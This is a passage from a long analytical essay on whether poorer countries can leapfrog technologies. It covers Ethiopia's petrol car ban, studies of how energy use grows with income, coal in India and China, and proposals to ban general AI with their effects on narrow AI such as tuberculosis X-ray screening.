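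The national totals are also inconclusive. Ethiopia had 11.2 vehicles per 1,000 people in 2022. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Ev Adoption Gains Pace After Gas Car Import Ban* (2026) puts the fleet at 1.7 million vehicles, or 13 per 1,000 people, which would mean it grew despite the ban. Other reports still give 1.2 million, or about 9 per 1,000, which would mean it shrank. The lower figure seems to come from 2020 data, so growth is more likely. But these totals include motorcycles and lorries, so the number of cars outside the capital could still have fallen.

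The first reading probably fits Addis Ababa and the second fits at least some people elsewhere. Whether the government needed a ban is less clear. Electric vehicles were still under 1 percent of the fleet after sixteen months of tax breaks and grew quickly only once the ban was in place, which suggests that the ban mattered. But petrol prices, the currency system and the range of Chinese models available were also changing.

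There may be a better test if Ethiopia lifts the ban to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules, according to an Ethiopian negotiator, don't allow import bans like this one. *Ethiopia to Reconsider Auto Import Ban as Part of WTO Accession Efforts* (Endale, 2026) reports that the trade minister told WTO members in April that Ethiopia intended to replace the ban with a customs duty before it joined. If Ethiopians kept buying electric cars when they could legally import petrol ones, that would strongly support the first reading. But a very high duty would spoil the test, and the negotiator said the government would look for other ways to discourage petrol cars. Talks were still going on in November 2026.

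### Choosing a ban and having one imposed

Ethiopia's government chose this ban for its own reasons and could adjust it over time. It exempted ambulances, made arrangements for cars stuck in port, and gave local assemblers more time. It can also drop the ban if WTO membership seems worth more. A country may not have this freedom if others agree to a ban on its behalf. The ban might start before the country's chargers are ready, and the country would need other governments' consent to make an exception.

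People in Bahir Dar are already in a similar position. Officials in Addis Ababa made the rule, and most of the chargers are there too. The ban may still be good for the country as a whole, but people in Bahir Dar had little say in it and got little help adapting to it.

A ban that is hard to change also has advantages. A charging station owner in Addis Ababa now has to worry that petrol cars will return, and a binding agreement would remove that worry. Ethiopia's current trade minister made a similar case for WTO membership in November, calling it an anchor for reforms that would guard against "policy reversal" (WTO, 2026). But her government is negotiating the terms and can still decide not to join. Poorer countries might not have that choice under a ban on general AI if the countries that build general AI wrote the rules.

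## National energy use in rich and poor countries

LED bulbs, solar panels and electric cars are cleaner or more efficient than the technologies rich countries used when they were poorer. But a country can adopt all of them and still use as much energy as rich countries did at a similar income, because a family that saves on lighting may spend the money on running a refrigerator. Goldemberg's claim was about whole economies, so if leapfrogging saves much energy, national totals should show it. Economists have checked by comparing energy use in poorer countries with energy use in rich countries when their incomes were similar. The two main studies reach opposite conclusions.

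### How energy use grows with income

The income elasticity of energy demand is the percentage by which energy use rises when income rises by one percent. *Revisiting the Income Elasticity of Energy Consumption* (Liddle and Huntington, 2020) estimated an average of about 0.7 for 78 rich and poorer countries. At that elasticity, energy use per person grows by about 7 percent when income per person grows by 10 percent.

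When the elasticity is below 1, a growing economy uses less energy per dollar of output over time, even if it follows the same path as earlier countries. In the example, income rises from 100 to 110 and energy use from 100 to 107, so energy per dollar falls by almost 3 percent. In a handbook chapter, *Prices, Income and Energy Demand* (2020), Liddle and Huntington point out that this makes some climate promises easier to keep, because several governments, including those of China and India, have set targets for emissions per unit of output. It also means that falling energy intensity alone is not evidence of leapfrogging. A country has leapfrogged only if it uses less energy, or adds less as it grows, than richer countries did at the same income.

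Economists usually estimate the elasticity by fitting an equation like this one to many countries and years:

- ln(energy per person) = a + b × ln(income per person) + c × ln(energy price)

Here b is the income elasticity. The equation includes the price of energy because people use less when it is expensive, and without it the effect of an oil crisis could be mistaken for an effect of income. Energy use responds slowly because people keep cars and boilers for years. Suppose a 10 percent rise in income adds 1.4 percent to energy use in the first year, and each later year adds 80 percent as much as the year before. The additions are 1.4, 1.12, 0.9 and so on, eventually totaling 7 percent. This long-run total is the relevant figure for leapfrogging.

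### Van Benthem's test

Arthur van Benthem worked on long-term scenarios at Shell, where his team assumed that efficient technology would keep China's energy growth below what rich countries had experienced. Later, as an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, he tested this assumption in *Energy Leapfrogging* (2015), using data on 76 countries from 1960 to 2006.

The incomes of today's poorer countries overlap with the past incomes of rich countries in the range from $3,500 to $10,000 per person. Van Benthem estimated each group's elasticity within this range in five ways, which differ in how they account for changes over time unrelated to income, such as better technology everywhere.

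| Allowance for changes over time | Poorer countries today | Rich countries in the past |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all countries | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Separate for poorer and rich countries | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Separate for each income band | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Separate for each band and group | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.63 |

In the first row, income growth of 10 percent went with about 6.6 percent more energy use in poorer countries, but 2.3 percent more in rich countries when they had similar incomes. The poorer countries' figure is higher in every row, whereas leapfrogging would make it lower, but the difference is never statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Van Benthem also found that poorer countries didn't use less energy in total than rich countries had at the same income.

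These results don't entirely rule out leapfrogging. The first row nearly does, but in the last row the gap is small and the margin of error is large, so the poorer countries' true elasticity could have been about 0.3 lower than the rich countries'.

Van Benthem thinks efficient technology did save energy, but other changes cancelled out the savings. People now buy more things that use energy than people with the same income once did. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *Leapfrog or Backfire?*, he gives the example of a small Suzuki that sold in India for $3,500 and went 40 miles on a gallon of petrol. It used much less fuel than an American car of the 1920s, but many more people could afford one. He exaggerates when he calls the Ford Model T a luxury for the American upper class, since Ford sold millions of them. But cars, refrigerators and air conditioners have become cheaper, and their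 greater efficiency is part of the reason people can afford to run them.

Van Benthem also thinks that heavy industry has moved to poorer countries. When the United States was poor, it had few richer customers to make steel for, whereas China uses much of its energy to make goods for export. He looked at industry and other sectors separately and found that this move could explain only part of the result. His evidence that people's spending has become more energy-intensive is only suggestive.

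If he is right, leapfrogging was disappointing for the climate but good for the people who did it. They got more light, cooling and travel from each unit of energy, and they also used more energy, much as Pakistanis did when solar power became cheap.

### A longer run of data

Liddle and Huntington (2021), in *There's technology improvement, but is there economy-wide energy leapfrogging?*, repeated the test with more data on rich countries in the 1960s and 1970s and on poorer countries between 2007 and 2016. They found the opposite, with an elasticity of around 1 for the early rich countries and a significantly lower one for the recent poorer countries. In a 2019 draft, *Leap-Frogging and Energy Consumption*, they roughly estimated that leapfrogging had slowed the growth of energy use in poorer countries by about 35 percent, which is about the effect of an elasticity of 0.65 instead of 1.

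The two studies differ mainly on rich countries in the past, for which van Benthem's first estimate is 0.24 and Liddle and Huntington's is about 1. Van Benthem's first estimate for poorer countries, 0.67, would fit Liddle and Huntington's account quite well.

Liddle (2022), in *What Is the Temporal Path of the GDP Elasticity of Energy Consumption*, attributes the difference to the years each study covers. He gives the span of van Benthem's data as 1978 to 2006, not 1960 to 2006, apparently because the price data start in 1978. Most of today's rich countries had probably passed $10,000 per person by then, so an estimate of how they behaved at lower incomes would rest on few cases. Liddle and Huntington's figure for the early years isn't very precise either. For 22 rich countries between 1960 and 1973, Liddle found elasticities from 0.74 to 1.16 depending on the method, all with wide margins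 of error.

A third group, Csereklyei and colleagues, compared 99 countries at ten-year intervals from 1971 to 2010 and found an elasticity of about 0.7 throughout, which suggests no leapfrogging. But they ignored energy prices and had almost no data from before the first oil crisis in 1973. Liddle thinks the oil crises changed the elasticity. Oil prices roughly tripled between 1973 and 1974 and doubled again by 1980. Rich countries responded with more efficient cars and machines, and their power stations stopped burning oil. He estimates that rich countries' elasticity fell from about 1 to about 0.6 and has stayed there since 1986.

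If so, poorer countries skipped the wasteful growth that rich countries had in the 1960s, an example of Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness. But they only match how rich countries grow now. Liddle and Huntington also warned in their draft that the result depends on which incomes are treated as comparable and how the spread of technology is dated. Their data suit the question better than van Benthem's, so some saving seems likely, but I wouldn't put much weight on the 35 percent figure.

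### Energy use while a country industrialises

An average elasticity can hide how energy use grows while a country industrialises. Semieniuk (2026), in *Industrialization and Energy Demand*, looked at 16 countries that grew quickly at some point since the nineteenth century, from Sweden and Japan to Vietnam. While they industrialised, their energy use nearly always grew at least as fast as their output. His figures for some recent cases give output and energy use at the end of each period as multiples of their starting levels.

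| Country and period | Output | Modern energy | All energy, including firewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1980–2018 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| Bangladesh, 2000–2018 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Vietnam, 2003–2018 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Uganda, 1990–2018 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Ethiopia, 2005–2018 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Rwanda, 2006–2018 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Counting firewood makes energy use appear to grow much more slowly. India's energy use grew about as fast as its output if firewood is excluded, but only about half as fast if it is included. Semieniuk excludes it because a wood fire wastes most of its heat, so a family that switches to gas needs much less energy to cook the same meal. But excluding it means some of the measured growth is only gas replacing wood, and he accepts that his method may slightly overstate how fast energy use grew.

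Semieniuk's results conflict less with an average elasticity of 0.7 than they seem to. In a 2002 study described in Liddle and Huntington's handbook chapter, Gately and Huntington grouped poorer countries by how their economies had grown. The elasticity was about 1 in countries whose incomes rose steadily by at least 2 percent a year, but only about 0.5 in oil importers with slow and uneven growth. A country catching up with rich ones may therefore need much more energy than the average implies.

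Climate forecasts often assume that poor countries' incomes will grow much faster than their energy use. Semieniuk examined scenarios for Africa in the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In those that meet the main climate targets, average African income reaches roughly today's world average by 2050, while energy use per person stays below half of today's world average. In one scenario, output grows 6.5 times and energy use 2.5 times, and in three others total energy use hardly changes. Part of the saving comes from electric motors, which waste less energy than engines, but energy use also grows slowly in the scenarios with little or no climate policy.

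Semieniuk concludes that Africa will either need far more energy than these scenarios allow or grow much more slowly. Slower growth would be bad for Africans, even if it looked like leapfrogging in the energy figures. He also worries that richer countries could press African governments to keep energy use low.

### Less carbon from the same amount of energy

The data in these studies end between 2006 and 2019, before solar panels and batteries became as cheap as they are now. Electric cars could also change how much energy a given income requires. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the electric vehicles added in 2025 replace about half a million barrels of oil a day, or roughly 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy a year. It estimates that electricity use by electric vehicles grew by 66 TWh that year. Coal plants lose about three-fifths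 of their heat, so even if they generated all of that electricity, they would burn only about 165 TWh of coal.

The studies also measure energy use rather than carbon emissions. Ethiopia could use as much electricity as a rich country once did and still emit very little from its power stations, because its electricity comes from hydropower. By Van Benthem's test, this would not be leapfrogging, even though Ethiopia would have skipped coal. Testing whether poorer countries can skip fossil fuels requires looking at where their energy comes from.

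### Coal in India and China

In 2025, electricity from fossil fuels fell by 0.9 percent in China and 3.3 percent in India, the first fall in both countries in the same year this century, according to Fulghum and colleagues. Carbon Brief's *Coal power drops in China and India for first time* dates the last joint fall in coal power to 1973. The two countries' power sectors caused 93 percent of the rise in the world's carbon dioxide emissions between 2015 and 2024, so even a pause in their growth matters for global emissions.

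Fulghum and colleagues' figures imply that fossil fuels' share of electricity fell in one year from about 62 to 58 percent in China and from about 77 to 73 percent in India. China's share fell even though its electricity demand grew 5 percent, because clean sources grew by even more.

India's fossil generation fell by 52 TWh, in large part because of the weather. Milder temperatures reduced electricity demand by an estimated 32 TWh, and a strong monsoon added 21 TWh of hydropower, which together slightly exceed the fall. Demand grew by only 49 TWh, compared with more than 100 TWh in each of the previous four years. Solar and wind added 75 TWh, which is not yet enough to cover demand growth in a normal year.

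Coal use is rising again in 2026. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* forecasts growth of 4.2 percent in India and 1 percent in China, where coal use would reach about 5 billion tonnes. The agency attributes the growth to hot, dry weather linked to El Niño, expensive gas after the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, and growing demand for electricity. India also burns more coal each year to make iron and cement, and solar panels do little to change that. The IEA expects China's coal use to dip slightly in 2027 if tensions in the Middle East ease, but India's to keep growing.

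India looks less dependent on coal than China was at the same income. India's output per person, adjusted for local prices, passed $10,000 in 2025, a level China reached in 2010. India now generates 205 kilowatt-hours of wind and solar power per person, compared with 37 in China in 2010. Solar power was nearly ten times as expensive then, so China could hardly have done the same.

Wind and solar supply only about a seventh of India's electricity. A larger difference from China is that Indians use less than half as much electricity per person as the Chinese did in 2010. As incomes doubled from $5,000 to $10,000, yearly electricity use rose by about 500 kilowatt-hours per person in India and 1,500 in China. Fulghum and colleagues attribute the difference to India's larger service sector. Some of India's apparent leap therefore comes from having less heavy industry, which could change if it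 builds more factories.

### Africa's different starting points

Coal's share of Africa's electricity fell from 45 percent in 2005 to 24 percent in 2025, when renewable sources overtook it. These continent-wide figures are a poor guide to the typical country south of the Sahara. South Africa burns most of Africa's coal, so the average depends heavily on how much power its ageing plants produce. Nigeria relies mostly on gas, while Kenya and Ethiopia get nearly all their electricity from renewable sources. A falling coal share can also mean a country is burning more gas.

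Kenya and Ethiopia have clean electricity thanks to hydropower and geothermal energy, but it is unclear whether they can keep it clean as they use far more of it. Most African countries have less of these resources. In South Africa, much as in India, new solar panels mostly compete with existing power stations.

### China made the clean technology with coal

Countries that now buy cheap solar panels and electric cars get most of them from China, which did not skip coal itself. Between 2018 and 2025, China's yearly electricity generation from fossil fuels rose by 1,145 TWh, more than four times India's increase, while it fell slightly in the rest of the world combined. Over the same period, Chinese factories became the main suppliers of the solar panels that other countries used to avoid burning more fuel.

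Some of the carbon that importers avoid is therefore emitted in China, as van Benthem's point about exports would suggest. The trade still reduces emissions overall, because a panel produces far more electricity over its life than is used to make it. But Pakistan and Togo buy their panels ready-made, so they are not proof that a country can build modern industry without fossil fuels.

China is now also the largest user of the solar panels it makes. It installed 58 percent of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, and wind and solar supply 22 percent of its electricity, slightly more than the OECD average. Its factories are becoming cleaner, but they grew to their present size mainly on coal power.

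Catching up as a producer can take a long time, as China's car industry shows. *Limits to Leapfrogging in Energy Technologies?* (Gallagher, 2006) examined the three main joint ventures between Chinese and American carmakers. Until the late 1990s, American technology brought little improvement in fuel use or pollution. Chinese firms depended on foreign partners for advanced designs because they couldn't yet develop their own, and Chinese environmental rules were too weak to force a change. Gallagher argued that China needed both stronger firms and stricter rules.

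China has since become the world's largest car exporter and makes most of the world's electric cars. This is consistent with Gallagher's argument, because it happened after Chinese firms had developed the skills she thought they lacked and after the government had supported electric cars for years with subsidies and regulation. Buying foreign designs had not been enough. Chinese firms overtook their rivals in batteries and electric motors rather than in petrol engines, where foreign companies had a lead of many decades.

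## What a ban on general AI would still permit

Ethiopia could ban petrol cars with an order to customs, because officials can tell what a car runs on. AI systems are much harder to sort. The same language model can mark homework, advise a nurse and write software, and even its developers don't know everything it can do. Proposals to ban general AI therefore set very different boundaries. All of them would leave narrow AI legal, and most would also let people keep using today's general-purpose models. But none seems to set aside money for narrow AI in poorer countries.

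### What the proposals say

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is the shortest. It gives no technical limit and doesn't mention poorer countries.

Under *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, governments would prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years while they build international institutions and a science of controllable AI. National regulators would license AI development and limit systems that improve themselves. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder describes superintelligence as AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks. By this definition, a system that beats doctors only at reading X-rays would not count. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour explain that ControlAI doesn't support a ban on new American data centres, because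 such a ban wouldn't directly address the danger.

Other proposals limit training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. In *Close the Gates* (2024), Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposed holding AI at roughly the level of that year's best models. His later essay, *Keep the Future Human*, sets looser limits but adds other rules (see "How to not build AGI"). The strictest text is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon.

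| Proposal | Most operations allowed in training | Fastest a model may run |
|---|---|---|
| *Close the Gates* | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁶ per second |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ per second |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ for a new model, 10²³ for changes to an existing one | No fixed limit |

Keep the Future Human would let a company train a model with 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, while the draft treaty's limit is a thousand times lower and would prohibit training GPT-4 again. All the numbers are provisional. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up some useful AI, possibly for decades.

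### A superintelligence ban, a freeze, and narrow AI alone

People use "a ban on general AI" to mean at least three policies, and the comparison with clean energy is different for each.

A ban on superintelligence alone, as in the October 2025 statement, would change little for poorer countries at first. They would keep the general-purpose models they use now and would probably get better ones for some years, so they would have no particular need to leapfrog to narrow AI.

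*Close the Gates* proposes a freeze, which would keep existing general-purpose models in use but stop anyone from building stronger ones. The draft treaty goes further by requiring new models to be smaller than many existing ones. Under the treaty, general-purpose models would stay about as good as they were when it began, and most improvements would have to come from narrow AI. This is more like Pakistan, where people added solar panels to a grid they already had, than like a village that never gets a power line.

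A policy of returning to narrow AI alone would let a hospital keep its X-ray software but require it to give up its language model. That policy would really test whether a country can develop without general AI, but none of these proposals includes it.

A freeze could still turn into something close to a return. Scher and colleagues argue that if someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments will have to control the use of models as well as their training. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up work on superintelligence very much. Models have improved a lot since then, so a freeze agreed today might require taking some of them out of use. The draft also says that if inspectors can't establish what a large group of AI chips is doing, its owner must switch it off, which would stop any narrow software running on it.

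### Drawing the line by training compute

Compute is a crude guide to what a model can do, but inspectors can measure it before training begins, when nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities. Large amounts of compute also require expensive chips from a handful of manufacturers, so governments have a reasonable chance of finding out who has them.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, passes this test easily. According to Aguirre, it took about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Even the draft treaty would let anyone use up to 10²² operations, fifty times as many, to train a model without approval.

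A medical language model is a harder case. Suppose a health ministry downloads an open language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and trains it further on medical text. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the parameters times the tokens, which are words or parts of words. Under the draft treaty, the ministry could use:

- without approval: 10²² ÷ (6 × 70 billion) = about 24 billion tokens
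- with approval: 10²³ ÷ (6 × 70 billion) = about 240 billion tokens

The smaller amount is equal to about 180,000 long books, so the ministry could probably do all it wanted without asking permission. It would need about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group the treaty would leave unmonitored. Together, the 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025.

If the ministry wanted to do more, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to visit and approve the training in writing. They would also need supervised access to the training data, which might include patient records. The draft requires safeguards against copying, but a ministry could reasonably hesitate to grant that access.

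Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* counts compute differently, adding the operations used to train the original model to those used to adapt it. For a distilled model, the total also includes the operations used to train the larger model that supplied its training material. Small models often depend on large ones. A medical model distilled from one that broke the cap, for example, would be illegal even if it ran on a phone.

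### Drawing it by breadth, autonomy or approved use

Keep the Future Human uses three properties to classify AI systems that fall below its compute caps. A system is strong in generality if it can do many tasks, including ones its developers didn't train it for. It is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much human oversight, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. The rules are stricter for systems that are strong in more of these properties.

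- Strong in one: no rules for training, but perhaps a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, before release.
- Strong in two: registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before release.
- Strong in all three: government approval before training, and much stronger guarantees of safety and control before release.

The essay lists AlphaFold as expert but not general, and GPT-4 as the reverse. Neither counts as autonomous, so both fall into the same lightly regulated group. A general system can therefore be lightly regulated if it is weak in other ways.

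The medical language model would probably face more rules. If it answered questions as well as a specialist and could still write letters or computer code, it would be strong in both generality and intelligence. If it also ordered tests and prescribed drugs by itself, it would be strong in all three, and the strictest rules would apply.

Autonomy is hard to apply as a test because the definition includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre notes that a software wrapper can turn a language model into an agent, a program that pursues goals by taking actions. A cautious regulator might treat a clinic's question-answering software as autonomous because someone else could turn it into an agent. Aguirre also expects national authorities to approve safety cases wherever people can use a model. Many poorer countries have no authority able to do this, so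 they would have to wait or rely on another country's judgment.

Scher and colleagues say that AI research for particular applications is "permitted and encouraged". Their examples are medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. But the research must not advance general abilities. AlphaFold fits this description well. A medical language model may not, because a better way to train it to reason about symptoms might also improve its reasoning about other things.

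The treaty's chief administrator could make exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the training limit, although either the United States or China could veto them. These exceptions would help narrow systems that needed a lot of compute, but a health ministry might not know whether its project was legal until officials abroad had decided.

### Models that people have already downloaded

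By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft treaty's limit and had released many of them openly. Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't stop people from using the released models, but think governments can prevent large modifications, because those take many chips. A freeze can therefore work fairly well even if people keep using models they have downloaded.

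To return to narrow AI, a government could forbid hospitals, schools and companies to use general-purpose models, and could order cloud providers to stop offering them. It would have much more trouble with private copies of openly released models. One of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, can run on a single H100 GPU. People can also copy its files indefinitely, so it would not gradually disappear the way petrol cars do as they wear out.

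New chips could make a ban on general AI easier to enforce. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that do only a limited amount of computation before a remote authority has to renew their licence. The authority could shut down even a downloaded model by refusing to renew the licence. Software updates could add some of these controls to existing chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install them.

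Licensed chips would create a worse kind of dependence for poorer countries than imported solar panels do, because even a chip already in use would stop working if someone abroad withheld permission. Narrow software that can run on an ordinary laptop would avoid this problem.

### How much of the benefit would remain

Aguirre argues that a ban would sacrifice surprisingly little. He thinks AI within his limits is probably enough to help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger, or at least that people are far from exhausting what it can do. Some of the most capable systems, such as those for recognising images or making scientific predictions, are narrow and need little compute. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* adds that medical researchers need powerful tools more than they need to be replaced. It admits that some cures would take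 longer and calls this a real loss.

Much of this is an argument for a freeze, because the AI within Aguirre's limits includes general-purpose models like GPT-4. The same is true of a remark he quotes from Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind. Webb thought the models available at the time could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained larger ones, but he assumed developers would keep refining models of that size. The draft treaty would forbid much of that refinement, so his estimate may be too optimistic under the treaty, and we can learn very little from it about narrow AI alone.

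A footnote in *Close the Gates* suggests one reason narrow AI alone might disappoint. Driving seems like a single task, and a fairly small system can do it most of the time, but doing it reliably enough for the road takes wide knowledge of the world. The same may be true of some medical tasks. Software can look for signs of tuberculosis in an X-ray without knowing much else, but a system that recommends treatment may need to understand a patient's other illnesses, work and home. Aguirre suggests that developers could split a permitted training budget equally between general ability and a speciality. This might work well, but the result would not be narrow AI.

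Aguirre also argues that if general AI turns out to offer some enormous benefit, people can wait to build it until they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still share in the rewards. People who die of a treatable disease in the meantime will miss out, and more of them live in poorer countries. But a catastrophe would hurt those countries too. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. If the risk is anywhere near that high, a delay of some years seems very valuable, even to people who would lose by it. If the risk is a thousand times smaller, the case for a long ban is much weaker.

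### Can anyone police the boundary?

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, matching the GPT-4 of 2023 would take:

- in 2023: 2 × 10²⁵ operations
- after about 2.7 years: 10²⁴, the draft treaty's limit for a new model
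- after about 7 years: 10²², the most that anyone could use without approval

After seven years, someone with 16 chips could train a model like GPT-4 in about a week without needing permission. The estimate is an average of past trends, and one invention could shorten the time considerably.

Aguirre would lower the limits as methods improve, though he accepts that compute could eventually stop being a useful measure. Lower limits would also start to cover the larger narrow models. Scher and colleagues would instead ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They dislike restricting research but think the treaty would fail without this ban.

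The proposed ban would hurt narrow AI because it also covers the design of more efficient AI chips. Solar power became useful to millions of Pakistani families because panels kept getting cheaper. A treaty that stopped chips from improving would remove one of the main ways narrow AI could become cheaper for poorer countries.

Governments would have to find the chips too. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably still easy to find those with 10,000, but quite difficult to find those with fewer than 100. They would rely on sales records, inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Research would be harder to monitor, although they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most powerful models. ControlAI's plan also needs national regulators that politicians can't easily overrule, and China's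 government seems unlikely to create one.

A high limit on compute is probably the easiest boundary to enforce, because only very large data centres could exceed it. A return to narrow AI would be the hardest to enforce, because inspectors would have to judge what each of a great many small models could do.

Critics can also object that narrow systems may become general. Within a few years of building AlphaGo, DeepMind developed MuZero, which learned Go, chess and dozens of video games without being told the rules. Keep the Future Human classifies MuZero as strong in generality.

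Connecting several permitted systems could also produce a general one. Aguirre accepts that such a network might be superhuman, but argues that it would be easier to control than one giant model, because its parts could exchange messages in ordinary language that people could check, and governments could add further limits. He acknowledges that this works only if developers deliberately build the network so that people can follow it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on any application once it began to advance general abilities, and could extend the rules to kinds of AI that work quite differently from today's. This would close the gap in principle, but officials would have to notice the change in time.

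### What the proposals offer poorer countries

Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology should be available to all members. The stated aim in their own preamble is only "to preserve access" to the benefits of AI. Their draft also has no article like the one in the nuclear treaty under which members should help one another develop peaceful uses, with attention to the needs of developing areas.

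Treaty members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while countries outside the treaty would normally be refused them. A sketch of how negotiations might proceed mentions "pooled resource mechanisms" that would let countries benefit from AI without running their own programmes, but it doesn't give an amount or name anyone who would pay. The treaty's governing council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year. If that pushed up prices, the poorest buyers would probably be the first to go without.

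Both of Aguirre's proposals offer countries that sign technical support only for managing their AI systems. That might help a government set up a regulator, but it would not pay for an X-ray machine or someone to operate it.

Poorer countries would also have little say under the draft treaty. The council would begin with only the United States and China, which could amend the text if both agreed. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large groups of AI chips. Every supercomputer counts as such a group under the draft, so a national weather service might have to accept foreign inspectors and could lose its computer if its government withdrew.

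These countries have some bargaining power because a ban has to cover everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Governments that want a ban therefore have a reason to offer other countries benefits for joining. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists cooperation on AI governance among the reasons for sharing AI's benefits, along with economic growth and giving poorer countries more control over their own technology. But the draft treaty also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military force, so a reluctant country might face threats instead of an offer.

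*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a single agreement to distribute AI's benefits and reduce its risks, with separate protocols for urgent problems. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that the way AI is developing could exclude billions of people from its benefits, and that existing governance has no systematic way to prevent this. A ban on general AI could include a fund for narrow AI along these lines. Without one, a clinic that can't afford X-ray software today would be no better able to buy it under a ban, even though the software would be legal.

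## Tuberculosis screening and weather forecasts: AI built for one task

Almost any ban on general AI would still permit weather forecasting models and software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Poorer countries already use both. The software can read an X-ray as well as a specialist, but that is only one step towards curing a patient. AI forecasts reached 38 million Indian farmers in 2025, though how much the farmers gained is less clear.

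### How software scores an X-ray

Tuberculosis is a curable bacterial disease that mostly affects the lungs. About 10.7 million people fell ill with it in 2024 and over 1.2 million died, according to the World Health Organization's news release *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025). Laboratories confirm a case by finding the bacteria in sputum, the mucus people cough up. That test costs too much to give to everyone, and many infected people have no symptoms that would send them to a clinic. Screening teams therefore X-ray people first and test the sputum of those whose lungs look abnormal.

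Someone has to read those X-rays, and South Africa's public health service has only a quarter of the radiologists it needs (Copelyn, 2024, *Beyond the hype, what might AI actually mean for healthcare in SA?*). Developers train the software on thousands of X-rays labelled "tuberculosis" or "healthy", until it picks up patterns that go with the disease, such as a difference between the two lungs. It then gives each new X-ray a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 depending on the product. The health programme chooses a cut-off score, and everyone above it gets a sputum test.

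A low cut-off catches more cases but sends more healthy people for testing. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues measured this trade-off for 12 products on South African X-rays in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (2024). If a team screened 1,000 people, 20 of whom had tuberculosis, the accuracy they found for two of the products would give roughly the following results.

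| Product and cut-off | People sent for a sputum test | Have tuberculosis and are sent | Have tuberculosis and are missed | Healthy but sent anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB, cut-off 3 out of 100 | 452 | 18 | 2 | 434 |
| CAD4TB, cut-off 12 out of 100 | 304 | 16 | 4 | 288 |
| Lunit, cut-off 0.07 out of 1 | 335 | 18 | 2 | 317 |
| Lunit, set to send only 100 people | 100 | 15 | 5 | 85 |

In the first row, CAD4TB caught 89.9 percent of cases and correctly cleared 55.7 percent of people without the disease. It would therefore send 20 × 0.899 = 18 cases for testing, along with 980 × 0.443 = 434 false alarms. Moving the cut-off to 12 saves 148 sputum tests but misses two more cases. The better choice depends mostly on how many tests the programme can afford.

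These figures come from people who already had symptoms or an X-ray a doctor considered abnormal, so they may not hold for a whole population. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) pooled five South African community studies in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* and got a worse result. When CAD4TB caught 90 percent of cases, it cleared only 44.9 percent of people without tuberculosis, which would mean 540 false alarms in the example.

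A large Ugandan study, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2026), is more encouraging. It covers people aged 15 and over who had X-rays whether or not they had symptoms. Only about 17 percent scored 0.1 or more on the software qXR. The researchers estimated that, at a much higher cut-off, qXR caught 75 percent of tuberculosis cases and cleared 96 percent of people without the disease. But they asked for sputum only from people who scored 0.1 or more, and assumed that 0.1 percent of the other 44,000 or so had tuberculosis. If the true share were 0.5 percent, qXR would have caught closer to half of all cases.

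### What the World Health Organization recommends

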